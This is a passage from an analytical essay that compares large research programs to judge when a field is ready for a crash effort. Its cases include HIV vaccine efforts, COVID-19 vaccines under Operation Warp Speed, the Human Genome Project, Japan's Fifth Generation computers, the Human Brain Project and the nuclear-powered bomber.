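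| Mosaico | 2019 | About 3,900 in Europe and the Americas | A similar mosaic vaccine | No protection |

RV144 is the only trial with a positive result, and that result was fragile. In the main analysis, 51 vaccinated people and 74 in the placebo group became infected. A gap that large would appear about one time in 25 if the vaccine did nothing. In Imbokodo the numbers were 51 and 63, according to *Exploring HIV Vaccine Progress in the Pre-Clinical and Clinical Setting*. Researchers designed HVTN 702 to build on RV144, and early trials of the new version of the vaccine produced encouraging immune responses. But when the organizers stopped HVTN 702 in 2020, 129 vaccinated people and 123 in the placebo group had caught HIV. HVTN 702 took place in Africa, with a different subtype of the virus and a population at much higher risk than in RV144, which took place in Thailand. Its failure therefore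 doesn't prove that the RV144 result was luck, but it makes luck more plausible.

The STEP vaccine trial harmed some participants. *Clinical immunogenicity assessment of HIV/AIDS vaccines* explains that some men already had immunity to the cold virus that carried the vaccine. In uncircumcised men with this immunity, vaccination seems to have stimulated the cells that HIV infects.

Preliminary tests misled the researchers as well. The mosaic vaccine protected 67 percent of monkeys against a related virus, but *HIV Vaccine Development at a Crossroads* notes that the strong immune responses in the animals did not recur in people. Counting infections is a reliable final test of an HIV vaccine, but it takes years and thousands of volunteers. The F-1 engineers could set off a small bomb in a running engine and know within a second whether a design was stable, while HIV researchers had no reliable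 test that was as fast.

### Why HIV is so hard to vaccinate against

Most successful vaccines copy a natural immune response. People who recover from measles then resist it, so vaccine makers need only provoke a similar response without the disease. Almost nobody clears HIV, and Baltimore said in 1997 that researchers were "trying to design something dramatically better than nature". HIV also copies itself into the DNA of the cells it infects, so a vaccine has very little time to act before the infection is permanent.

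Antibodies are the obvious way to block HIV, since they can stick to the spikes the virus uses to enter cells, but HIV has several defenses against them. Its spikes are coated in sugars like those on human cells, which the immune system mostly ignores. The virus also mutates very fast. Strains within one subtype can differ genetically by 15 percent, and strains from different subtypes by up to 40 percent, according to *Nucleic Acid Vaccines Encoding Proteins and Virus-like Particles for HIV Prevention*. The parts of the virus that attract the most antibodies act as decoys. They vary freely, so an antibody that fits them on one strain is useless against most others, according to aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026).

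A small number of people with HIV eventually make broadly neutralizing antibodies, which reach past the sugars to parts of the spike that the virus can't easily change. They usually appear too late to help the person who makes them. A vaccine that led the body to make them before infection would probably work against many strains. But the B cells that can develop to make these antibodies are extremely rare, and they must first acquire an unusual series of mutations.

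### Guiding the immune system step by step

Germline targeting is an attempt to steer B cells through that series. Researchers design a first injection to activate the rare starting cells, then several boosters to favor the mutations they want. Each booster is a little more like the real virus than the one before.

Researchers have now tried the early steps in people. In a trial called IAVI G001, the first shot produced the desired starting cells in 97 percent of recipients, according to *Nanotechnology-Enabled Vaccines for Malaria, Tuberculosis, HIV, and Dengue*. A booster could still have stimulated the wrong cells or failed to push the right ones further, and Willis, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2025) expected the whole strategy to fail if one booster could not advance the right cells. They tested this in 60 American volunteers and found that a different second shot did move the cells toward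 broad neutralization, as reported in *Vaccination with mRNA-encoded nanoparticles drives early maturation of HIV bnAb precursors*. A companion trial of 18 people in Rwanda and South Africa showed that the first step works there too. Nobody in these trials has yet made the finished antibodies, and 18 percent of the American volunteers had skin reactions, some lasting months.

HIV vaccine research has gone further in monkeys. According to McCurry-Schmidt's *New HIV vaccine shows unprecedented success in preclinical study*, about 44 percent of macaques in a study published in *Nature* in June 2026 developed broadly neutralizing antibodies in their blood. The researchers did not test whether the animals could resist infection. IAVI's *Vaccination induces HIV bnAbs in primates, bolstering germline-targeting strategy* (2026) adds that blood from the best responder showed activity at a level expected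 to protect animals.

Guenaga, Ádori and colleagues (2026) vaccinated macaques with a different series of spikes attached to tiny fatty spheres. They report in *Vaccination generates broadly cross-neutralizing antibodies to the HIV Env apex* that after six immunizations, all six macaques could neutralize more than 49 percent of a panel of 67 strains, and the best could neutralize 70 percent. The panel included a few strains whose spikes were in the vaccine. The individual antibodies they isolated also worked poorly against strains with a particular sugar near the target, and about half of strains have that sugar.

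Researchers are still working to make the method practical. Phung, Freeman and colleagues gave macaques a redesigned first shot as mRNA (*HIV broadly neutralizing antibody precursor maturation induced by mRNA vaccination*, November 2026). Even so, Gray (2026) expects the next efficacy trial to be at least five years away. It will also be harder to run, because good preventive drugs now exist and organizers can't ethically leave volunteers without them.

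Shane Crotty, who helped lead the June study, compared it to an Apollo mission, with one exceptional goal and a long series of inventions on the way. The comparison fits better than it would have in 1997 because researchers can now name the intermediate steps and measure progress at each one without a trial of thousands of people. They still don't know how many boosters a person would need or whether the antibodies would last.

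In May 2025 the NIH announced that it would end its funding for the two main HIV vaccine research consortia. According to AVAC, an HIV prevention advocacy group, that funding was worth about $67 million a year, or roughly a tenth of world spending on HIV vaccine research. The whole program had a budget of $258 million. Healthbeat's *Trump administration is ending multiple HIV vaccine studies, scientists and officials say* (2025) reported that officials told researchers the government preferred "currently available approaches". Lambert (2025) found that many in the field thought they were closer to a vaccine than ever.

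### What vaccine makers already had in January 2020

On January 10, 2020, Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19. Within about three days, Moderna and the NIH had settled on a vaccine design. They gave the first dose to a volunteer on March 16.

COVID-19 vaccine developers could move so quickly because other researchers had solved the slow problems years before. One was getting mRNA into cells intact. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions that cells read to make a protein of the virus, but the body treats foreign mRNA as a sign of infection and destroys it. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that changing one of mRNA's chemical letters largely prevents this reaction. Other researchers spent years developing fatty particles that protect RNA and carry it into cells. American regulators approved the first drug to use these particles, for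 a rare nerve disease, in 2018.

Designing the protein was also slow. The coronavirus spike changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and the most useful antibodies recognize the earlier shape. In 2013 scientists at the NIH showed how to hold a protein from a different respiratory virus in its earlier shape, which greatly improved the antibodies made in response to it. By 2017 some of them, with colleagues elsewhere, had done the same for the coronavirus that causes MERS by changing two of the spike's amino acids. Moderna and Pfizer made the same change in their COVID-19 vaccines.

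Earlier coronavirus outbreaks had also shown researchers what a vaccine should target. Casadevall and Fang wrote in 2016 that researchers responding to SARS in 2003 had the virus's genome within weeks and protective antibodies within months, and that this experience was helping against MERS. Four years later, it also proved useful against COVID-19.

HIV research also contributed to the COVID-19 vaccine. The main task of Clinton's vaccine center, which opened around the turn of the century, was to develop an AIDS vaccine, according to a White House summary of his policies. The 1997 program missed its goal by a wide margin, but scientists at the center did much of the work on stabilizing the coronavirus spike, which helped in designing the COVID-19 vaccine.

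A vaccine from the German company CureVac suggests how much the earlier discoveries mattered. It used fatty particles and a stabilized spike, but its mRNA lacked Karikó and Weissman's chemical change. It was 48 percent effective, about half as effective as its rivals. It also used a low dose and faced newer variants of the virus, so the chemistry may explain only part of the gap.

### Paying for factories before the trials ended

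The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020, with the Manhattan Project as one of its models. The goal was to have 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, with the first doses available by January 2021. Its leaders backed six main candidates based on three technologies, so that the program could still succeed if one technology failed. By mid-August they had committed about $11 billion to the six, and the total for vaccines later approached $20 billion.

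| Developer | Type | Early US commitment | Efficacy in a main trial | US authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion, for doses only | 95% | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $2.5 billion | 94% | December 18, 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Spike gene in a cold virus | $1.5 billion | 66% | February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford | Spike gene in a cold virus | $1.2 billion | 74% | Never |
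| Novavax | Spike protein | $1.6 billion | 90% | July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Spike protein | $2.1 billion | None at first: the initial version was too weak in older people | Never |

The trials ran at different times and used slightly different definitions of illness, so small differences between the percentages mean little. Pfizer's result was based on 170 cases of COVID-19 among about 44,000 people, with 8 cases in the vaccinated group and 162 in the placebo group.

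Companies normally wait for such results before they build production lines, because most vaccine candidates fail. Warp Speed paid for factories, vials and the doses themselves while the trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, the government would throw the doses away. This cut the wait for manufacturing without shortening the safety trials. In early 2021, workers at a Baltimore plant contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson vaccine, spoiling up to 15 million doses, and the plant's owner and regulators later discarded many more. But COVID-19 was killing about 3,000 Americans a day in January 2021, so it was worth risking $2 billion on a candidate that never reached Americans.

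Warp Speed deserves less credit for the first vaccine than it often gets. Pfizer paid for its own development, and its German partner BioNTech had help from the German government. Warp Speed guaranteed Pfizer a customer, but that mattered less to a rich company than it did to Moderna or Novavax. Production also started slowly. Companies had released about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, roughly a fifth of the planned 300 million, although supply grew quickly that spring.

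All six candidates targeted the spike protein, so all six would have failed if antibodies to the spike had not protected people. The search for cancer viruses also relied on a single premise, but the COVID-19 researchers already had good evidence for theirs from SARS, MERS and animal studies.

### HIV and COVID-19, signal by signal

The two vaccine programs are useful to compare because they had the same kind of goal. The table applies the six readiness signals to HIV when Clinton set his deadline and to COVID-19 when Warp Speed began. As before, the marks are judgments.

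| Signal | HIV, May 1997 | COVID-19, May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal with a trustworthy test | Partial: infections in a large trial settle the matter, but no quick test predicts them | Strong: the same kind of trial, with cases arriving fast and better early indicators |
| Known cause and effect | Weak: nobody knew which immune response would protect people | Strong on the target, partial on how long protection would last |
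| Working small-scale core | Weak: a live, weakened virus protected monkeys but was too dangerous for people | Partial: vaccines had protected monkeys, and human trials had begun |
| Separable remaining tasks | Weak: trials could run separately, but nobody could list the steps to a good design | Strong: trials, factories, vials and distribution |
| Progress that rises with effort | Weak: ten years of human trials without a convincing candidate | Unclear: only four months of work |
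| Enough skilled people | Strong | Strong |

Comparing COVID-19 with HIV rules out several explanations for the failure to make an HIV vaccine. The goal was clear, and the field had able people. Many of them worked on both diseases, and the NIH organized its COVID-19 trials largely through its existing HIV trial network. The field also had the delivery technology. Johnson & Johnson used the same cold virus, Ad26, to carry its COVID-19 vaccine and the HIV vaccine tested in Imbokodo and Mosaico, and Moderna made the mRNA for the volunteers that Willis and colleagues studied. The field also has stabilized versions of HIV's spike, which Guenaga and colleagues used in every shot. But HIV researchers still had to learn how to make the immune system produce antibodies that it almost never makes.

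A lack of money is harder to rule out as the explanation, because HIV vaccine research never got $20 billion at once. But if $67 million was a tenth of the world's annual spending on that research, twenty years at that rate would total more than $13 billion, comparable to Warp Speed. Most of Warp Speed's money also went to late-stage trials, production and buying doses, and in 1997 HIV researchers had no vaccine worth producing.

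Comparing HIV with the coronavirus can't fully separate the effect of missing knowledge from that of natural difficulty. HIV would be a harder target even if researchers understood both viruses perfectly, and a vaccine against it might always need more shots and give weaker protection. In either case, though, nobody could have told a funder in 1997 what to build.

The HIV vaccine trials were also slow for reasons other than a lack of ideas. COVID-19 was spreading so fast that Pfizer knew whether its vaccine worked within four months of starting its main trial, while the HIV vaccine trial RV144 took about six years. Mann was right that more and earlier trials would have taught researchers something, and a program with more money could have run several at once and learned sooner that those vaccines didn't work.

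The discovery of better antibodies is the best example of what more money might have done. In 2006 IAVI, a nonprofit that develops HIV vaccines, began collecting blood from about 1,800 people with HIV on several continents. Three years later, its partners found a human antibody called PG9 in one of the samples. It binds the spike in much the same way as the antibodies Guenaga and colleagues have since produced in macaques. Part of the delay was due to a lack of laboratory methods that could test antibodies from thousands of single B cells, but collecting the blood mainly required money and organization. Funders could have paid for that in 1997, at a tiny fraction of the price of a vaccine factory.

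## Can a large project first build the tools it lacks?

HIV researchers had to wait for some of their laboratory methods, but a large program can sometimes develop the missing methods itself. The best-known example is the Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read the order of all 3 billion bases, or chemical letters, in human DNA. At 1990 prices, that would have cost two to five times the project's budget. The project finished in April 2003, more than two years early. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and Europe's Human Brain Project also began before their tools existed, but both missed their most ambitious goals.

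### Putting off the sequence

In the 1980s most laboratories sequenced DNA with a method that Frederick Sanger's group had published in 1977. Researchers copied a fragment of DNA many times, adding altered bases that stopped the copying at random points. They sorted the copies by length in a gel and worked out the sequence from the order of the bands. One gel could resolve only 250 to 500 bases. The longest stretch of human DNA that anyone had sequenced was about 150,000 bases, or 0.005 percent of the genome.

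In the National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), a committee led by the biologist Bruce Alberts weighed three options. The United States could open one or a few large centers and start sequencing at once, pay for better technology first, or make no special effort. A skilled worker could finish at most 100,000 bases a year, so sequencing the genome with existing methods would have taken 30,000 person-years and $3 billion. The committee expected that without a special effort the sequence would take more than 20 years to complete, if it was ever completed. It therefore recommended developing the technology first.

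The committee wanted mapping to begin immediately. A map records the positions of landmarks along the chromosomes, so that researchers can later tell where each sequenced fragment belongs. The committee also wanted researchers to sequence simpler organisms, such as yeast, a worm and a fruit fly, and to develop faster machines. Until the machines improved, researchers would sequence human DNA only in pilot projects of about a million bases each. The budget was $200 million a year for 15 years. The committee divided these years into three five-year phases. In each phase, researchers would take on work five times as complex as in the previous one, for the same money.

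Alberts's committee admitted that the technology did not exist, but thought it was broadly clear how to develop it. The committee could name every step in sequencing, and thought the slowest was probably preparing small fragments, which nobody had automated. It could also point to rival prototypes. Groups at Caltech and DuPont were replacing radioactive labels with four fluorescent colors that a machine could read, and a Japanese consortium was building robots to sequence a million bases a day. Experts disagreed about which approach would win, so the committee advised against large production centers and recommended funding parallel paths through competing grants.

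### From dollars to cents

The NIH and the Department of Energy, which ran the American project together, turned this advice into a rule in their 1990 plan, *The First Five Years*. Sequencing then cost $2 to $5 a base. The agencies would not consider sequencing a whole chromosome, or any other work larger than a pilot, until the cost fell below 50 cents a base.

They thought it "by no means certain" that improving the existing machines would be enough, so they also encouraged more speculative methods. One method sorted DNA fragments in very thin tubes, called capillaries, instead of in a slab of gel. Capillary machines later produced most of the human sequence.

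Researchers finished a genetic map in 1994, a year ahead of schedule, and practiced sequencing on bacteria, yeast and worms. In April 1996 the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of the NIH, announced in *Pilot Study Explores Feasibility of Sequencing Human DNA* that it would give six centers $60 million over three years. The centers tried different methods. For example, a group at the Whitehead Institute designed a robotic system for a team of 25 people, while one at Stanford did more mapping first to simplify the later computing. NHGRI also wanted to learn whether large-scale sequencing with only one error in 10,000 bases was affordable.

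NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project* reports that by March 1999 the pilot teams and their partners abroad had finished sequencing 260 million bases, close to 10 percent of the genome, and had met the accuracy standard. Their average cost had fallen to 20 to 30 cents a base, and NHGRI started full-scale sequencing.

| Date | Cost per base | Cost of 3 billion bases at that price |
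|---|---|---|
| 1988 estimate | $1–2 | $3–6 billion |
| 1990 estimate | $2–5 | $6–15 billion |
| Price required before scaling up | 50 cents | $1.5 billion |
| March 1999 | 20–30 cents | $600–900 million |
| November 2002 | Under 9 cents | Under $270 million |

The 1990 estimate is probably higher than the 1988 one because it covered more of the preparation and checking. The 2002 figure comes from *The Human Genome Project* by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who each led one of the agencies or charities that paid for the work. They attribute the fall in cost to many improvements, including better enzymes and dyes, robots, software and the capillary machines.

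At a meeting in Houston in February 1999, Francis Collins, who led NHGRI, proposed finishing a working draft of the genome by the spring of 2000, 18 months earlier than planned. To do this, the centers had to raise their output about tenfold in a few months. Earlier attempts to more than double or triple output in a year had nearly always failed, and the new capillary machines worked badly at first. But 20 centers in six countries were sequencing 1,000 bases a second by January 2000, whereas the best-equipped laboratories of the mid-1980s had managed about 1,000 a day.

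Only these last four years looked much like a crash program. NHGRI estimates that the draft cost about $300 million worldwide and that finishing it cost another $150 million. The whole American project cost $2.7 billion, much of which went to maps, other organisms, new technology and research on ethics.

The project was only partly responsible for making sequencing cheap. Private companies made the machines, and the price kept falling after the project ended. By late 2015, a draft of one person's genome cost less than $1,500. But the two agencies had helped pay for the development of capillary sequencing, and the centers gave manufacturers a reason to build machines for large-scale work.

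### A private rival

In May 1998 Craig Venter and his backers formed a company, Celera, to sequence the human genome before the public centers did. The public centers divided the genome into segments with known locations and sequenced each one. Celera used shotgun sequencing on the whole genome, breaking it into random pieces and relying on computers to fit them together. It planned to charge for access to its data, while the public centers posted theirs within 24 hours.

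Three former Department of Energy directors concluded in *Notes from a Revolution* (*Issues in Science and Technology*) that both methods worked and that the race produced a genome sooner than either side would have alone. The dates fit this account. In the fall of 1998, leaders of the public project planned to complete a draft by December 2001, but within months they moved the date to the spring of 2000. However, Collins and colleagues say that scientists at some of the largest centers had been asking for a dramatic acceleration since the mid-1990s, so Celera was probably not the only reason for the earlier date.

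The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, but they kept arguing over whether Celera could have assembled its version without the public data. When a new analysis of Celera's sequence appeared in 2004, Venter told The Scientist he hoped it would end "all this whining".

A rival can speed up a program, but competition from Celera also made some of the results less useful. The economist Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that Celera's temporary control over the genes it had sequenced reduced later research and product development on them by 20 to 30 percent, compared with if they had always been public.

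### Was it bad science?

Many biologists had opposed the project. David Baltimore, who later led the American HIV vaccine effort, estimated that the work would take 100 years. At a 1986 meeting, the geneticist David Botstein warned, not entirely seriously, against "mindless big science". He then served on the committee that recommended the project. In *The Case Against Gene Sequencing* (1987), the cancer researcher Robert Weinberg remarked that opponents had been quieter in public than supporters.

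Objections to the Human Genome Project grew louder in 1990, when Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, circulated a letter headed *The human genome project* that called the project "mediocre science, terrible science policy". He also told the New York Times that it was "bad science". Rechsteiner hoped for 5,000 letters of protest, but the acting head of the NIH received letters from 55 scientists, according to Utz in *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea*.

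The critics were wrong about several practical matters. Rechsteiner expected delays and overruns, but NHGRI (2003) reported that the project had cost 10 percent less than planned. He also predicted that the work would be drudgery fit only for technicians. Much of it was repetitive, but it attracted engineers, mathematicians and computer scientists as well as biologists. Baltimore's estimate of 100 years would have been about right if the machines had not improved after 1985. He and the project's supporters were really disagreeing about how fast the machines would improve, which a funder could check every year.

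The argument about "junk" DNA was partly right. Critics said that 95 percent of the genome doesn't code for proteins, and the figure turned out to be about 98 percent. Some of this noncoding DNA helps control when genes are active, though the function of much of it is still unknown. Janet Stavnezer, who had made the junk argument in 1990, later called the project "most important and wonderful".

Rechsteiner was right that a sequence doesn't quickly lead to a treatment. He pointed out that researchers had known the sequence and structure of RAS, a cancer protein, for years without finding a drug. In 2021, 18 years after the project ended, American regulators approved the first drug that directly targets a RAS protein. If the planners had promised cures by 2005, much as the backers of the War on Cancer had promised a cure within a few years, people would probably remember the project as a failure.

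Nobody can settle the argument about what the money could have achieved elsewhere. Rechsteiner calculated that $200 million a year would fund 1,000 ordinary research grants. The Harvard microbiologist Bernard Davis objected to bringing centrally administered "big science" into biomedical research, and he told the Senate that individual researchers would sequence the genome anyway. They might have, but probably much later. The project was less centralized than Davis feared, because competing laboratories did most of the work under peer-reviewed grants.

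### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer. Its planners hoped for machines that could hold a conversation, translate between languages and reason like an expert. The ministry set up a research institute in Tokyo called ICOT, led by the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi, and electronics companies lent it young engineers.

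Fuchi's team chose two tools at the start. One was logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, given a list of parents and their children and the rule that a grandparent is a parent's parent, it can find all the grandparents. The other tool was hardware built to run logic programs on many processors at once. Computers of the time could perform perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 logical inferences per second, and the team's goal was between 100 million and a billion.

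By 1992 ICOT had built several of these parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and had roughly reached the lower end of the target. It had also written an operating system in a logic language, and a program that proved some new results in algebra. The government had spent about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million. But none of the machines could converse or reason broadly like an expert, and computer companies had little use for the technology. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

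Meanwhile, general-purpose computers had caught up. Makers of ordinary microprocessors sold them by the million and could afford to bring out a faster design every year or two, while ICOT built only a few of each machine. Suppose engineers spend four years building a special machine designed to be five times as fast as today's ordinary computers. If ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months, they will be more than six times as fast by then, and the special machine will already be slower than they are. In a short follow-up project, ICOT wrote software that let its programs run on ordinary computers.

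Faster hardware would not have been enough in any case. A logic program can use only knowledge written down as rules, and nobody knew how to write down common sense. Today's conversational AI systems learned mostly from enormous amounts of text. They do run on many processors at once, so Fuchi was right about the value of parallel hardware. But the chips that made this affordable were originally designed for video games, which had a mass market.

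Defenders of the project said that it had always been basic research and that outsiders had exaggerated its goals. But the planners' early descriptions were ambitious enough to alarm the American and British governments, which started computing programs partly in response. Defenders also pointed out that the project had trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists, which was a real benefit.

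### A brain inside a supercomputer

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told an audience that a simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. He was already building a detailed simulation of a small piece of rat brain in Lausanne, Switzerland. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project for one of its largest research grants. The project was expected to cost about €1 billion over ten years. Markram and his colleagues proposed to collect what scientists knew about the brain, combine it in a supercomputer simulation, and use the simulation to study disease and design new kinds of computers.

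Many neuroscientists thought this was premature. In July 2014 more than 150 of them sent an open letter to the European Commission, and several hundred others later signed it. They considered the project too narrow and likely to fail. Its leaders had just dropped most of the research on cognition from the core plan. The signers also complained that decisions were not transparent and that the people making them had a stake in the money. They asked for an independent review and threatened to boycott the project if they did not get one.

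In March 2015, a mediation committee led by Wolfgang Marquardt, who ran a large German research center, agreed with most of the criticism. It found that the project had raised unrealistic expectations, and it recommended restoring the research on cognition and reforming the management. The project's board had already voted to dissolve the three-person executive committee that included Markram. Katrin Amunts, who maps the structure of the brain, became scientific director in 2016. Under the new leadership, the project mainly built shared tools for other researchers and gathered them on an online platform called EBRAINS.

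The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million, of which the European Union paid roughly two-thirds. It produced a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain, two brain-inspired computers, and personalized brain models that doctors were testing as an aid to epilepsy surgery. It did not simulate a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons. The best-known simulation from Markram's separate Swiss project, published in 2015, modeled about 31,000 rat neurons.

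Opinions were divided when the project ended. Amunts and her colleagues pointed to the tools and the habit of collaboration it had created, and the European Commission gave EBRAINS further funding. Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who had signed the open letter, thought the project had studied pieces of the brain without explaining how they work together. Both views are reasonable, because the project produced useful tools for six hundred million euros, but the European Union had chosen it largely for its promise of a simulated brain.

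### Why only the genome project reached its goal

The genome planners could measure how far they were from having the tool they needed. At 50 cents a base, for example, sequencing the genome's 3 billion bases would cost $1.5 billion. ICOT also had a measurable target, in inferences per second, but nobody knew how many a computer would need to hold a conversation, or whether any number would be enough. The Human Brain Project had no agreed measure at all. Neuroscientists disagreed about how much detail a simulation needed and how anyone would know that it was right. Planners therefore need both a measurable target and good reason to think that hitting it will achieve their goal.

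The projects also differed in how easily their leaders could change course. NIH and DOE had set a target price without choosing a machine to meet it, so they lost little when one method proved better than another. They issued new five-year plans in 1993 and 1998 and stopped funding centers that fell behind. ICOT reviewed its work periodically and changed its programming language, but kept logic programming and special hardware to the end. The Human Brain Project changed direction only after a public revolt, and then largely by giving up its original goal.

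Partial results were also more useful in the genome project. Scientists were using the maps to find disease genes years before they had the full sequence. If the price of sequencing had stayed at a dollar a base, they would still have had the maps and the genomes of several smaller organisms. The brain atlas is useful in a similar way, but a partial brain simulation is hard to use when nobody can tell which parts are correct. ICOT's machines lost most of their value once ordinary computers could do the same job.

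The genome project also had an easier problem, because it needed a cheaper version of something that already worked. On NASA's readiness scale, sequencing by hand was close to the top, while simulating a whole brain was near the bottom. Genome researchers practiced on a small worm, *C. elegans*, and finished its sequence in 1998. Neuroscientists had published the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, but by 2013 nobody had a simulation that convincingly reproduced its behavior. If the Human Brain Project had followed the genome project's plan, it would have started with the worm and held back most of the money until a simulated worm behaved like a real one.

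## Could readiness have been judged at the time?

A funder has to judge a field's readiness before spending the money, without the hindsight that makes it easy to say the Human Brain Project should have started with a worm. The table below rates ten programs on the six readiness signals when each one scaled up, based on what people knew by then. Split marks from earlier tables, such as Apollo's "strong on flight paths, weak on combustion", are shown here as "partial". The last column compares the result with the original goal and ignores by-products.

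| Program and date | Goal and test | Cause and effect | Working core | Separable tasks | Progress with effort | Skilled people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, December 1942 | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong | Unclear | Partial | Reached |
| Apollo, May 1961 | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Reached |
| Human genome, March 1999 | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Reached early |
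| COVID-19 vaccines, May 2020 | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong | Unclear | Strong | Reached, with doses late |
| Nuclear aircraft, November 1954 | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | Never flew on nuclear power |
| Cancer viruses, 1964 | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial | Unclear | Partial | No cancer vaccine |
| War on Cancer, December 1971 | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak | Partial | Strong | No general cure |
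| Fifth Generation, 1982 | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial | Unclear | Partial | Fast machines that could not converse |
| HIV vaccine, May 1997 | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | No vaccine |
| Human Brain Project, 2013 | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Unclear | Strong | No simulated brain |

All four programs that reached their goals score "strong" on having an agreed goal with a trustworthy test, and none of the others do. Knowledge of cause and effect also separates the two groups fairly well, since it was weak in five of the six failures and in none of the successes. Separable tasks are the next most informative criterion. A working core is less informative, because three failures and three successes had a partial one.

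Having plenty of skilled people made no visible difference to whether a program succeeded, since four of the six failures had them. But no program scores "weak" on this signal, probably because governments rarely start huge programs in fields that lack skilled people, so these cases can't show what a shortage would do. Whether progress rose with effort is "unclear" for half the programs, because they were too new to have a record.

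If four "strong" marks were assigned at random among ten programs, there would be a 1 in 210 chance that they matched the four successes exactly. But the person giving the marks knew how the programs turned out, so the match is weaker evidence than those odds suggest. Some of the marks are also debatable. For example, the HIV program gets only "partial" for its test because its one reliable test was slow. Raising that mark to "strong" would break the perfect pattern.

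### What people said beforehand

A better check is what people said before the results were known. Several doubters were right, among them Spiegelman on cancer, Baltimore on the HIV vaccine and the neuroscientists who protested the Human Brain Project. James Watson, whom Cook quotes on his blog, predicted that a big cancer program would bring "a massive expansion of well-intentioned mediocrity".

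But experts also doubted programs that worked. DuPont had doubts about the plutonium plant, Hornig about the F-1 engine, and prominent biologists about the genome project. Optimists did no better, as the 1984 forecast of an HIV vaccine shows.

The doubters who were right about cancer and HIV had named a missing piece of knowledge. DuPont and Hornig doubted that engineers could scale up a process physicists already understood in outline, and many of the genome's critics doubted that the sequence was worth the money. A funder could have noticed this difference at the time. The evidence for it is only a handful of remarks, though, and people tend to remember the warnings that came true.

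### An airplane that was too heavy

The six signals would have given little warning about the nuclear aircraft, which scores almost the same on them as Apollo. The US Air Force wanted a bomber that could stay in the air far longer than conventional fuel allowed, with a reactor heating the air in its jet engines. In General Electric's design, the air passed directly through the reactor, while in Pratt & Whitney's, liquid metal carried heat from the reactor to the engines.

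The manned nuclear aircraft program began in 1946 and cost $1.04 billion, according to GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*. In 1948 a panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology saw a "strong probability" that some kind of nuclear flight was possible, given enough money and good people. In 1953 the Air Force's scientific advisers wanted to halve the program because the state of the art did not justify it. But by November 1954 the Air Force had sped up the program again, and it soon asked for a bomber capable of a supersonic dash, to be in service in 1963.

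The engineers had some successes. In the same month, a small reactor at Oak Ridge ran at the temperatures a jet engine needs. In January 1956 General Electric ran a jet engine on the ground using only heat from a reactor. Convair, which was designing the airframe, flew a bomber with a small working reactor on board to test shielding, though ordinary engines powered the plane.

The problem was the weight of the shield needed to protect the crew from radiation. Each layer of a given thickness blocks the same fraction of the radiation that reaches it. If one layer lets through a tenth, cutting the radiation to a millionth takes six layers. A submarine can carry that much metal and water, and the Navy's *Nautilus* went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955.

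An airplane has to lift its shield, and the extra lift takes a more powerful reactor, which needs more shielding. Suppose that each ton on board requires *k* more tons of engine, reactor and shield to keep it in the air. Those tons need lifting too, so one ton of crew and bombs requires 1/(1 − *k*) tons in all. The total is 2 tons if *k* is 0.5 and 10 tons if *k* is 0.9, and if *k* is 1 or more, no airplane of any size will fly.

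Running the reactor hotter would have given more power for the same weight, but the available materials couldn't withstand the heat. When engineers worked out the bomber's design in detail, they found that it would be too heavy and its supersonic dash too short. The government canceled the bomber in December 1956, though research continued. General Electric later wrote that the flight goals had required "vast improvements in existing technology".

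This was an engineering bottleneck like the uranium barrier at Oak Ridge, except that no available material was good enough for the bomber the Air Force wanted. Besides listing tasks, planners should therefore compare the best measured performance with the performance they need, and ask what would close the gap. The genome planners did this when they set a target price for sequencing. In October 1956 a Pentagon official proposed a similar rule for the aircraft, which would have postponed engines and unessential buildings until the reactor had been shown to work. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) nevertheless began building an $8 million flight-test facility in Idaho the next year, which it eventually used for storage.

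GAO emphasized the program's unstable goals, which went through eight phases in nine years, rather than the materials. The Air Force replied that the goals had changed because estimates of what was achievable kept changing, so the instability was partly a result of the technical trouble. In July 1959 the Pentagon's research director complained of "brute force and expensive approaches" and said the program was at least four years from an aircraft that could "just barely fly", though the AEC's advisers had recently concluded that an experimental aircraft was possible. By then long-range missiles were taking over the bomber's job, which made such an aircraft even harder to justify. President Kennedy canceled the program in March 1961, two months before he asked Congress to commit to a Moon landing.

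### A timetable without the money

Unlike the nuclear aircraft, which had years of funding, American fusion research got an ambitious timetable in 1980 without the budget to match. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and magnetic fusion uses magnets to hold the hot fuel in place. In the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, the U.S. Congress called for a large engineering device by 1990 and a demonstration power plant around 2000. Congress found that progress was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers" and said the budget would have to rise by 25 percent in each of two years and double within seven, not counting inflation.

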